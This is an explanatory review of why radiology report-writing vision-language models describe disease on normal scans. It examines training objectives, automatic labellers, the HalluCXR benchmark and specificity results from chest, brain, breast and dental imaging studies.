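# Skewed training reports and invented disease on normal medical scans

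## Report-writing models and what counts as a normal scan

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a medical image. Research groups and companies have built report generators, which are vision-language models trained or prompted to draft these reports directly from the scan. A vision-language model takes an image, usually with a text prompt, and produces text about it. Much of the research concerns the chest X-ray, which is the most common imaging examination in the world and has very large public collections of images and reports.

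Report generators sometimes describe disease on scans that show none. Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, measured this error in six models and suggested that it occurs because the training reports describe disease too often, which biases the models toward reporting it. Testing this explanation requires knowing how the models generate text and defining what counts as a scan that shows no disease.

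### From image to words

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a report generator of a common design. It cuts a chest X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels into 1,369 squares of 14 by 14 pixels. An image encoder, a neural network already trained to pick out visual features, converts each square into a visual token, which is a list of numbers. (A token is the unit that a language model handles; in text it is a word or part of one.) A small second network, the adapter, translates the visual tokens into the format in which the language model represents words. *CWCD* (2026) describes the same arrangement and compares the result to a sequence of "visual words". The language model receives these together with a prompt, which in MAIRA-2 contains an instruction to describe the findings and, where they exist, the reason for the examination and the previous report.

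The model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step. As *Multimodal Large Language Models for Medical Report Generation via Customized Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes, the loop runs from a marker for the beginning of the report to a marker for its end. The probability of a whole report is the product of all the steps, a formula that *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives in general form. With w₁, w₂ and so on for the tokens, it reads:

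p(report | image) = p(w₁ | image) × p(w₂ | image, w₁) × p(w₃ | image, w₁, w₂) × …

The probability of each word depends on the image and on the words already written. The word "effusion" follows "small left pleural" almost regardless of the scan. The next word after "There is" may be "a" or "no", and that choice should depend on the scan. Grounding is the extent to which the text depends on what the image shows. The language prior is the text that a model favours because of its training on text and the prompt, whatever the image shows.

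The model is trained on pairs of scans and real reports. At each position it assigns a probability to the word the radiologist wrote, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the radiologist wrote "There is no pleural effusion". After "There is", the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "no" a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the model to lower the total penalty over all words of all reports. MAIRA-2 was trained on 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients, and its training adjusted the adapter and the language model but not the image encoder.

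This penalty doesn't measure whether the report is true of the patient. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes the objective for rewarding similarity to the reference report instead of grounding in the image. A wrong "no" can reverse a finding, but the penalty adds it to the same total as a wrong choice between "small" and "tiny". Most report generators still learn this way, according to *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), which proposes giving clinically important words more weight.

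Many developers now add reinforcement learning as a second training stage, in which the model writes whole reports and an automatic score rewards the better ones. The score usually measures clinical agreement with the radiologist's report. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, point out that this remedy is limited because the reward also omits whatever the radiologist left out.

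Some report generators have had no publicly known training stage dedicated to radiology. The six models Wang and Li tested included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, commercial general-purpose models that were given a scan and asked to describe it. Their developers disclose little about the training data.

### What a report leaves unsaid

Here is an invented report on a chest X-ray.

> **Indication:** Cough and fever. Pneumonia?
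>
> **Findings:** There is a small left pleural effusion. Old healed fracture of the right sixth rib. The heart is normal in size. No focal consolidation. No pneumothorax.
>
> **Impression:** Small left pleural effusion. No evidence of pneumonia.

A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, a consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid or pus, and a pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall. The impression is the radiologist's summary. The table sorts the content and shows what a correct list of findings would contain based on the whole report or on the impression alone.

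| Content | Kind of statement | From the whole report | From the impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small left pleural effusion | Positive finding | Effusion: positive | Effusion: positive |
| Old healed rib fracture | Positive finding | Fracture: positive | Fracture: blank |
| No evidence of pneumonia | Absence | Pneumonia: negative | Pneumonia: negative |
| No consolidation, no pneumothorax | Absence | Both negative | Both blank |
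| Heart normal in size | Absence, in positive words | Enlarged heart: negative | Enlarged heart: blank |
| Nothing on lung nodules or collapsed lung tissue | Silence | Both blank | Both blank |

Radiologists decide which absent findings to mention based on more than the image. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) found that the indication, or the reason for the scan, drives this choice, so a doctor who asks about pneumonia tends to get an answer about pneumonia. Habit also matters. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts radiologists who list every normal structure with others who mention only the important abnormalities. This difference can affect how report generators rank against each other. When Jeong and colleagues condensed the normal findings in the reference reports without changing the diagnosis, one of nine models rose from third to first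 on a widely used score.

A radiologist who writes "no pleural effusion" documents an absence, but silence about effusion "establishes neither presence nor absence", as Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) put it in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*. Language models differ in how they treat this silence. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight models an incomplete checklist of findings and a sentence denying one of the unlisted findings. The sentences all agreed with the patient's report, but one model accepted 1.0% of them and another accepted 97.0%.

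### Automatic labellers

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of reports by hand for every study, so they use labellers, programs that turn a report into a list of findings. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital along with a rule-based labeller of the same name. The labeller searches the impression for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It marks a finding positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if there is an uncertain mention but no positive one, and blank if there is no mention.

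The output has 14 entries: twelve kinds of abnormality, one for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and "No Finding". The program marks "No Finding" when none of the abnormalities is positive or uncertain, so an abnormality left blank has the same effect as one marked absent. An impression that consists only of "Feeding tube in satisfactory position" would be labelled "No Finding".

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *CheXbert*, replaced the rules with a language model, which they trained first on CheXpert's output and then on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists. They scored it by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a labeller misses findings or adds wrong ones. CheXbert averaged 0.798, compared with 0.743 for CheXpert and 0.805 for a radiologist. But it scored only 0.640 on "No Finding", its second-lowest result among the 14 entries.

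CheXpert also does poorly on the same entry in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital that many later studies use. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, had a radiologist label 687 of its reports by hand. The radiologist labeled 30 as having no finding. CheXpert labeled 26 of those correctly, but its precision was 0.382, so it put the label on about 68 reports in total, about 42 of them wrongly. The sample deliberately included a lot of disease, so the share of wrong labels should be smaller in the full collection.

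Labellers also make the opposite mistake, marking a condition as present when the report says there is no sign of it. Smit and colleagues cite a report containing the words "no evidence of pneumothorax or bony fracture", which CheXpert labelled as showing a fracture. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" but is labelled as pneumonia. Mistakes like these exclude healthy lungs from the normal group.

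### Why "no listed finding" does not mean healthy

Even a perfect labeller can recover only what the radiologist wrote. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 Stanford studies, one from five radiologists who saw only the images and the other from a radiologist who read only the impressions. Agreement on "No Finding" was 0.292, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 101 studies the image readers saw an enlarged heart that the report labels lacked, partly because radiologists in intensive care, where patients have one X-ray after another, often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. In 65 studies the report labels included an effusion that the image readers did not see, often because the reporting radiologist knew the earlier scans and wrote that an effusion had decreased.

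To measure how often reports omit findings, Kobayashi and colleagues asked two radiologists to re-read Stanford scans and counted a finding as present if either thought it at least probable. By that generous standard, the original reports failed to mention 14 of 32 enlarged hearts and 16 of 142 effusions. For a study of normal scans, it matters more how often a finding is present when the report doesn't mention it. At least one radiologist saw an effusion in 16 of the 81 scans whose reports did not mention one, or about a fifth.

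A normal scan, then, is one on which a study's reference standard records no disease, the reference standard being whatever labels or readings the study treats as correct. The standards differ:

- CheXpert's "No Finding" requires a report without any positive or uncertain abnormality.
- Wang and Li required no positive CheXpert finding, which as worded lets in a scan whose report merely suspects pneumonia. They did not penalise models for mentioning an uncertain finding, and when they treated uncertain findings as absent, error rates rose by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.
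- *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) counts a scan as abnormal only if it has a clinically significant finding that may warrant follow-up. An old healed rib fracture could pass as normal here, while CheXpert would list it.

### Fabrications and omissions

A fabrication is a finding that appears in the model's report but is absent according to the reference standard. An omission is a finding that is present but missing from the model's report. As a hypothetical example, a model is tested on 100 scans, 20 of which show a pleural effusion.

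| | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports effusion | 15 | 12 fabrications |
| Model does not report effusion | 5 omissions | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the finding in which the model reports it, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of cases without the finding in which the model does not report it, here 68 of 80, or 85%.

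Every finding on the list is absent from a normal scan, so a model can fabricate findings but can't omit any. Each finding is another chance to fabricate. If a model has a specificity of 95% for each of twelve findings, and its errors are independent, it will report a normal scan without a fabrication only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). An overall error rate that combines fabrications and omissions therefore means different things on normal and diseased scans.

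Some studies score sentences instead of findings. Bannur and colleagues measure precision as the share of generated sentences that the radiologist's report supports, and recall as the share of the radiologist's sentences that the generated report supports. Fabrications lower precision and omissions lower recall. What the radiologist leaves unmentioned affects these scores too. If the model correctly writes "no rib fracture" and the radiologist did not mention ribs, the sentence counts as unsupported. MAIRA-2's precision on MIMIC-CXR is 52.9%, and the other 47.1% of its sentences can include correct statements like this one as well as invented disease.

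### The argument in four premises

Wang and Li give their explanation in one sentence of their discussion, qualified with "likely", and they ran no experiment on training data. The full reasoning has four premises.

1. Training corpora over-represent disease.
2. Models learn those frequencies.
3. When the image guides the text weakly, the learned frequencies decide what the model writes.
4. On a normal scan, any disease written this way is a fabrication.

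Disease is over-represented in the training reports when it appears there more often than it occurs where people use the model. The difference between the two rates is the corpus skew. A collection of reports on mostly sick patients therefore has no skew for a ward where disease is equally common. Outsiders cannot count how often disease appears in the training reports of commercial models that keep their training data secret.

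Researchers can test whether a model has learned the frequencies of findings in its training reports by comparing them with how often the model writes each finding. A match is weak evidence, because a model that reported every scan correctly would also match those frequencies if the test set had a similar mix of findings. A stronger test is to train otherwise identical models on different proportions of disease and check whether those trained on more disease invent it more often.

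To test the premise about weak guidance, researchers need to take away the image's information. They can give the model a blank picture, a blurred one or another patient's scan and see what it still writes. If it reports disease at roughly the corpus rate, that would support the argument. A stock report of healthy anatomy, called a normal template, would count against it, because the model's learned habit would then be to describe scans as healthy.

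An experiment by Bannur and colleagues provides an example of such evidence, though it concerns phrasing rather than disease. Radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one. A version of MAIRA-2 trained without access to earlier scans or reports still wrote such comparisons, at close to the 75% rate in the dataset's reports. A version trained with earlier studies wrote far fewer comparisons when those studies were withheld in testing.

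The last premise is true by definition once a reference standard has declared the scan normal, so evidence can only test whether that declaration was correct. If radiologists re-read the supposedly normal scans and find the effusion that the model described, the original report missed it, and the model's finding should not be counted as a fabrication.

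## How often models report disease on normal scans

Studies have found that models report disease on anywhere from a few percent to more than 90% of disease-free scans, depending on the model, the prompt and what each study counts as disease-free. This section starts with HalluCXR, the benchmark behind Wang and Li's explanation.

### The HalluCXR experiment

Wang and Li took 856 frontal chest X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR and sorted them by their CheXpert labels. The sample contained 153 normal scans, 212 with one finding, 241 with two or three, and 250 with four or more. Each of six models received every scan three times, with a different prompt each time. This produced 15,408 outputs, including 459 per model for normal scans.

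Wang and Li tested six models. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash are commercial, while InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL are smaller general-purpose models that anyone can download. The sixth, BiomedCLIP, measures how well an image and a phrase match instead of writing text. It learned to do this from the figures and captions of biomedical articles. They had it list every CheXpert label whose match with the scan passed a fixed threshold.

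The three prompts asked for different things:

- An open-ended description: "Describe all findings visible in this chest X-ray image", with details such as location and severity.
- A yes or no on whether there is evidence of one named finding, followed by a brief explanation.
- A list of possible diseases: "Provide a differential diagnosis based on this image."

A program then searched each output for the twelve abnormalities on the CheXpert list, set aside any reported as absent, and compared the rest with the labels. An output counted as an error if it contained a fabrication or an omission. Two co-authors trained in clinical informatics checked 250 outputs by hand, and the program's results closely matched theirs (F1 0.959).

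To measure how dangerous the errors were, Wang and Li also had Gemini, a language model, read the labels, the radiologist's report and the output, and grade each error from 1 (no clinical impact) to 3 (wrong treatment or a missed finding). GPT-5.1 was a second judge, so they graded GPT-5.1's outputs with the keyword program instead.

The table gives the share of outputs with an error. For diseased scans it shows the lowest and highest rates among the three groups.

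| Model | Any error, normal scans | Any error, diseased scans | Severe error, normal scans | Severe error, diseased scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 7.6% | 65.7–81.1% | 32.8% | 33.0–42.1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.4% | 85.3–95.0% | 55.2% | 83.0–87.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54.0% | 70.0–78.8% | 42.9% | 39.5–55.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 69.3% | 66.5–66.8% | 75.8% | 71.9–77.6% |
| InternVL2 | 70.8% | 72.7–85.1% | 73.2% | 65.9–81.3% |
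| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 66.5–68.7% | 66.7% | 31.0–50.6% |

Every model that writes text reported disease in at least 43% of its outputs on normal scans. In some cases the report may be correct and the CheXpert label wrong. But the labels are the same for all six models, so labelling mistakes can't explain the difference between 43.4% and 89.1%.

The severity figures are less reliable. BiomedCLIP appears to make severe errors on 32.8% of its normal-scan outputs but errors of any kind on only 7.6%, because the two numbers come from different scorers. The judge finds errors in almost every output, including 34 of the 38 that human annotators rated free of error.

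### Normal scans against diseased scans

Wang and Li describe a "normal-image paradox", in which models make their most severe errors on normal scans. But only two of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT, err more often on normal scans than on diseased ones, and for LLaVA-NeXT the difference is less than three percentage points. The other four err less often on normal scans, so the error rates don't show a general problem with them.

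This comparison can't settle much either way, because only the rates for diseased scans include omissions. A program that never reported anything would have a rate of 0% on normal scans and 100% on diseased ones. BiomedCLIP comes fairly close to that, with 2,836 omissions and 1,794 fabrications over the whole test. Gemini 3 Flash has the opposite pattern, with 1,061 omissions and 6,143 fabrications. A fair comparison would count only fabrications on both normal and diseased scans, but Wang and Li do not report separate fabrication counts for each.

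BiomedCLIP retrieves labels and has no language model to continue a sentence with a likely disease. Its low rate is therefore weak evidence that biomedical training prevents fabrication in models that write reports.

The paradox rests on one statistic. Wang and Li put the severe share at 51.9% for normal scans and 27.4% to 43.8% for the three diseased groups, but they don't state what these are percentages of. The 51.9% does not match the share of outputs with a severe error. Averaged over the six models, that share is 57.8% for normal scans, 64.6% for scans with one finding, 57.5% for two or three findings and 55.6% for four or more, so normal scans rank second, behind scans with one finding.

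The 51.9% is therefore probably a share of individual errors. If so, the grading scale could produce much of the gap. Wang and Li's example of a moderate error is putting a real finding on the wrong side of the body, and their example of a clinically dangerous error is fabricating a pneumothorax on a normal image. A normal scan has no real finding whose side a model could get wrong or whose severity it could overstate. With fewer of these lesser errors, the severe ones make up a larger share.

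Wang and Li offered the training-data explanation to account for this statistic. They write that the pattern arises "likely because training corpora over-represent abnormal reports, biasing models toward pathological findings", and add that the request for a differential diagnosis may also encourage speculation. The gap in severity needs neither explanation if it comes from the scale, but we still need to explain why five models so often described disease on normal scans.

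Wang and Li also found that, across all scans, the models most often fabricated lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). The models most often missed an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest, 79.8%), fractures (75.0%) and pneumothorax (71.2%). The three most fabricated findings are also the three most common in the sample, which Wang and Li see as a sign that the models learned in training how common each finding is.

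That reading fits the premise that models learn how often each finding occurs, but differences in visibility could produce a similar pattern. A fracture or a small pneumothorax may appear only as a thin line, while "opacity" is a broad term that fits almost any pale area in the lung. The common findings in this sample are also larger and more broadly defined, so the result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

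### How the prompt changes the rate

The five text-writing models made errors in 96.5% to 98.8% of their differential diagnoses, 81.7% to 97.2% of their open-ended descriptions and 20.8% to 65.0% of their yes-or-no answers. These rates cover both normal and diseased scans. Asking for a differential diagnosis of a normal scan is a leading question because it presupposes a disease.

Outputs with an error were longer, averaging 1,297 characters compared with 402 for outputs without one. On normal scans, a randomly chosen output with an error is longer than a randomly chosen output without one about 79% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the prompts, since those that invite speculation also invite long answers. Among open-ended descriptions alone, the figure falls to about 65%, compared with the 50% expected if length were unrelated to error.

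The much lower error rates on the yes-or-no questions are misleading. The correct answer was "yes" for 79% of these questions, because the scan had the finding named in the prompt, and "no" for the other 21%. Normal scans have no findings, so all 153 must be in that 21%, and they make up about 85% of it.

LLaVA-NeXT got only 20.9% of its yes-or-no answers wrong, but its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 50.0%. A model would get this combination by answering "yes" every time, which is right on diseased scans and wrong on normal ones. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 3 Flash had a specificity of roughly 7%. Qwen2-VL instead usually answered "no", with a specificity of 88.8% and a sensitivity of 20.8%.

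An automatic "yes" could come from a bias toward reporting disease or from a tendency to confirm whatever the prompt suggests, and the answers would be the same in either case.

For GPT-5.1, the calculation gives a specificity of about 81%. If that figure holds for the normal scans, GPT-5.1 invented a finding in about a fifth of its yes-or-no answers on them. It would then have to have invented one in about 70% of its longer outputs to reach its overall rate of 54.0%. The model, its training and the scans were the same in both cases, so the form of the request strongly affected how often GPT-5.1 reported disease, whatever it had learned about how common disease is.

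### Models trained on radiology reports

The argument concerns models that learned from radiology reports, but HalluCXR did not include a dedicated report generator. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested one on normal scans in a small experiment in *Unlocking the Potential of Weakly Labeled Data*. They picked 30 normal cases at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and counted a report as wrong if it mentioned any abnormality. R2Gen, an older report generator that they trained on reports from the same collection, wrongly reported an abnormality in 12 of the 30 cases.

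Sun and colleagues' own method correctly reported 19 scans as normal, one more than R2Gen. With so few cases, R2Gen's true rate of correct reports on normal scans could plausibly lie anywhere between 42% and 75%. Still, this is a direct measurement of a specialist model, which reported disease on around 40% of normal scans.

They also ran the 30 scans through object detectors, which draw boxes around abnormalities and write no text. RetinaNet, a standard detector trained on only about 700 scans, marked no disease on 16 of the 30 and marked disease on the other 14. So a model can over-report disease without generating language, which suggests that report-writing habits are not the only source of false alarms.

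*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison with a stronger reference standard. It tested five report generators on the chest X-rays of 478 patients who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms. Every patient had a CT scan on the same day, and radiologists used it to decide which findings were present. CT shows the chest in cross-section and reveals much that is not visible on an X-ray, so this standard avoids the problem of findings missing from the original report.

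The table shows the specificity of the reports for four common findings.

| Report written by | Lung opacity | Pleural effusion | Enlarged heart | Nodule or mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 85.1% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 97.0% |
| AIRead | 70.6% | 92.0% | 77.9% | 87.4% |
| Lingshu | 89.1% | 90.2% | 61.5% | 99.5% |
| MAIRA-2 | 82.8% | 91.3% | 85.6% | 98.1% |
| MedGemma | 47.5% | 75.0% | 81.1% | 82.8% |
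| MedVersa | 86.9% | 97.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% |

These rates include patients with other findings, so they are not rates for normal scans. More than half of the patients had a lung opacity, and a patient without an effusion could well have had pneumonia. Over-reporting varied widely. MedVersa was close to the radiologists on three of the four findings, but MedGemma reported an opacity in 116 of the 221 patients who had none, while the radiologists did so in 33.

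MedGemma also found more of the real opacities, 76.7% against the radiologists' 60.7%. Lingshu, by contrast, rarely reported an opacity that wasn't there, but it found only 16.3% of the real ones and missed all nine cases of pneumothorax. Yet it reported an enlarged heart in 155 of 403 patients without one. A general bias toward reporting disease would not explain this difference between findings, so if training frequencies are responsible, they must affect each finding separately.

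MedGemma's reports had a median length of 275 words, while the radiologists' had a median of five because Korean reports are usually brief. The model with the longest reports also had the lowest specificity for opacity, but MedVersa wrote longer reports than Lingshu or MAIRA-2 and invented fewer effusions than either.

Lim and colleagues also give a separate "hallucination" rate, which covers content that a single frontal X-ray can't provide, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a detail of the patient's history. AIRead had a rate of only 0.3%, yet it reported an opacity in 65 of the 221 patients without one. Two of the researchers hold shares in the company that makes AIRead, although a colleague with no ties to the company handled the data and the analysis.

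In one of their cases, a 66-year-old woman came in with a fever, and all the readers considered her X-ray normal. But Lingshu's report described a nonexistent breathing tube in her windpipe.

In *MedVH*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models whether a chest X-ray showed a particular abnormality when it did not. CheXagent, which its developers had tuned on chest X-rays, correctly answered "no" 37.8% of the time, compared with 32.4% for GPT-4V and 4.4% for LLaVA, both general-purpose models. Among these older models, the one tuned on radiology therefore fabricated least, though it might be expected to fabricate most if disease-heavy radiology reports were the main cause.

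The two groups differed more when they wrote full reports on 200 chest X-rays. According to the reference labels, 46.1% of the diseases CheXagent named were absent, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4V. Specialist training may make a model better at reading X-rays but also bias it towards reporting disease, and a comparison between finished models shows only the net effect.

Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) give results for some newer models in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, which comes from Harrison.ai, the maker of the Harrison.Rad models. On 1,053 questions about whether an image was normal or abnormal, Harrison.Rad 1.5 was right 82.8% of the time, GPT-5.4 70.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 66.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 56.6%. Guessing would give 50%. These accuracies count invented disease and missed disease together, so they don't show which error a model makes more often.

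The comparison between the company's own two systems is more informative. Harrison.Rad 1.5+ adds software that queries the underlying model, and sometimes others, to produce fuller answers. It did worse than the plain model on the normal-or-abnormal questions, scoring 78.3%. It also did worse on a simulated version of a British radiology exam in which about half the images are normal, passing 15.7% of the exam sheets compared with the plain model's 24.3%. Mall and colleagues attribute this to its greater tendency to give detailed descriptions, which lost it marks on normal cases. As with GPT-5.1's longer answers, describing more seems to lower a model's score on normal images.

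### Brain, breast and dental images

Outside chest X-rays, many of the headline figures don't separate out scans without disease. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports fabricated findings in 74.4% of 2,520 assessments of X-ray, CT and MRI images, but that rate covers all the images together. Meddeb, Rangus and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the diagnostic accuracy of vision language models for neuroradiological image interpretation*, tested five models on 100 brain and spine cases, all of which had a diagnosis to find. Between 17% and 42% of the outputs contained invented findings. The authors suggest that future research test whether such models can tell normal scans from abnormal ones.

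In *Opportunities and Challenges of Visual Large Language Models in Imaging Diagnostics*, Nelles, Abou Zeid and colleagues (2026), a radiology group in Cologne, collected 100 brain MRI examinations of cancer patients. Half showed metastases, which are tumors that have spread from a cancer elsewhere in the body, and the other half served as controls without metastases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, both models from 2024, received two images of a single slice through the brain, along with the patient's history and the referring doctor's question.

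Both models reported a lesion in all 50 examinations with metastases, but also in nearly all of the 50 without. GPT-4o correctly identified only 4 of the metastasis-free examinations, a specificity of 8%, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 identified 2, or 4%. Because the models reported lesions in 96 and 98 of the 100 examinations, respectively, their perfect sensitivity is weak evidence that they can detect metastases.

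The models' errors in locating lesions cast further doubt on their detections. On examinations that did show a metastasis, GPT-4o named the correct side of the brain 62% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 76%. A guess would be right about half the time, and GPT-4o's result is statistically compatible with guessing. In some cases counted as successes, the model may have reported a lesion without locating the one in the image.

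Several parts of the experiment's design could have led the models to report disease, whatever was in their training reports. Every patient had cancer, and the prompt told the models to take the medical history into account. It also included the instruction "Indicate whether any pathological findings are visible" and asked for the size and location of any lesion. Nelles and colleagues name the history, the wording of the prompt and the use of single slices as possible causes. The controls were free of metastases but may have had other brain abnormalities.

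A newer model behaved similarly on mammograms. In *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation*, Alarifi, Aloufi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking the mammograms of 100 women who later had a biopsy. The biopsies found cancer in 61. ChatGPT flagged 58 of those cancers and 35 of the 39 cases without cancer, for a specificity of 10.3%, compared with 56.4% for the radiologists.

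These 39 women's scans are poor examples of normal scans, because a doctor had already seen something suspicious enough to justify a biopsy. The study also counted any rating of 3 or higher on the radiologists' standard scale as positive, though a 3 means "probably benign". Both choices lower specificity for any reader, including the radiologists. They don't explain why ChatGPT's specificity was so much lower than the radiologists' on the same cases, or why it named the correct breast in only 37 of the 61 cancers. Experts who reviewed its false alarms found that many corresponded to benign structures or to artifacts at the edge of the image.

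*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* tested whether ChatGPT-5 could recognize disease around the tips of tooth roots on dental X-rays, and found a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 12.5%. This means ChatGPT-5 reported disease in 87.5% of cases, whether or not they had the disease.

### Models that rarely report disease

Other studies found far fewer false alarms. In *Where Are We Now?*, Wu, Davis and colleagues (2026) asked three older models and a medical student whether each of 400 head CT slices showed bleeding inside the skull. Half of the slices did. Specificity was 40.0% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, 57.5% for ChatGPT-4o, 75.0% for Grok-2 and 94.5% for the student, but the student missed more than half of the hemorrhages.

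*Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification on CT Imaging* gave a general-purpose model composite images made from many slices of each scan. The model correctly classified 87% of the 39 scans without a hemorrhage but detected only 14% of the 36 hemorrhages.

The most recent of these studies, *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026), tested three much newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. It used 750 scans with and 750 without each of three findings: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung tissue (pulmonary edema) and a pleural effusion. The models had to say whether the finding was present or absent and give a confidence score from 0 to 100.

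GPT-5.4 almost never invented an enlarged heart, an effusion or edema. Its specificity was between 97.7% and 99.7% for each. But it detected only 29.3% of the enlarged hearts, 42.4% of the effusions and 4.3% of the cases of edema. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 97.3% of the cases of edema but also reported edema on 75.9% of the scans without it.

The next table collects these results, showing how often each reader reported the disease in question when it was present and when it was absent.

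| Study | Scan and disease | Reader | Reported when present | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelles and colleagues | Brain MRI, metastasis | GPT-4o | 100% | 92% |
| Nelles and colleagues | Brain MRI, metastasis | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% | 96% |
| Alarifi and colleagues | Mammogram, cancer | ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking | 95.1% | 89.7% |
| Alarifi and colleagues | Mammogram, cancer | Radiologists | 82.0% | 43.6% |
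| *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* | Dental X-ray, root-tip disease | ChatGPT-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Head CT, hemorrhage | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 84.5% | 60.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Head CT, hemorrhage | ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | 42.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Head CT, hemorrhage | Grok-2 | 47.0% | 25.0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Head CT, hemorrhage | Medical student | 42.5% | 5.5% |
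| *Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection and Subtype Classification on CT Imaging* | Head CT, hemorrhage | General-purpose model | 14% | 13% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Chest X-ray, edema | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 75.9% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Chest X-ray, edema | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.6% | 53.9% |
| Haupt and colleagues | Chest X-ray, edema | GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | at most 2.3% |

The gap between the last two columns reflects how much the answer depends on the scan, and their overall level reflects how readily the reader reports the disease. ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays has no gap and a high level, as we would expect from the argument about training reports if a model uses little information from the image and defaults to reporting disease. The general-purpose model on composite head CT images also has almost no gap, but its level is low. It used just as little information from the image but defaulted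 to reporting no hemorrhage, so weak dependence on the image doesn't always lead to invented disease.

Haupt and colleagues' data also complicate the idea that models fabricate whatever is most common. On the same 750 disease-free scans, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported an enlarged heart in 55.1% and an effusion in 19.6%. Effusions were more common than enlarged hearts in Wang and Li's sample from MIMIC-CXR, though the frequencies in Gemini's undisclosed training data could be different.

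GPT-5.4 answered "absent" for most of the diseased scans, even though its confidence scores distinguished them from scans without disease better than the other two models' scores did. Haupt and colleagues used the scores to calculate how often each model rated a scan with a finding as more likely to have it than a scan without it. For GPT-5.4, this happened 84% to 88% of the time across the three findings.

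How often a model invents disease depends partly on its threshold for calling a finding "present" rather than "absent". Later training or the wording of a prompt could shift that threshold without changing what the model learned from reports. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had very different thresholds even though they received identical images and instructions. If both learned from reports that overrepresent disease, something else kept GPT-5.4 from reporting disease on normal scans.

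## What it means for a corpus to over-represent disease

The argument assumes that training corpora over-represent disease. To check this, we have to choose what to count and which patients to compare the count with. The same collection of reports can support the assumption under some choices and contradict it under others.

### What to count

A hypothetical corpus contains ten chest X-ray reports on six patients. One patient is in intensive care and has five X-rays, all abnormal. A second patient has one abnormal X-ray, and the other four have one normal X-ray each. The normal reports all consist of the same eight stock sentences, such as "The heart is normal in size", which average six words. In each abnormal report, two sentences describing disease replace two of the stock sentences. These descriptions average twelve words, and no two are alike.

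| Unit | Total | Abnormal | Share abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Reports | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Sentences | 80 | 12 | 15% |
| Words | 552 | 144 | 26% |
| Different sentences | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Disease appears in a larger share of reports than of patients because doctors scan sick people more often. It takes up a small share of the sentences because a report on a sick patient still describes a lot of healthy anatomy. The last row counts each stock sentence once, however often it recurs, so the varied descriptions of disease outnumber the normal sentences.

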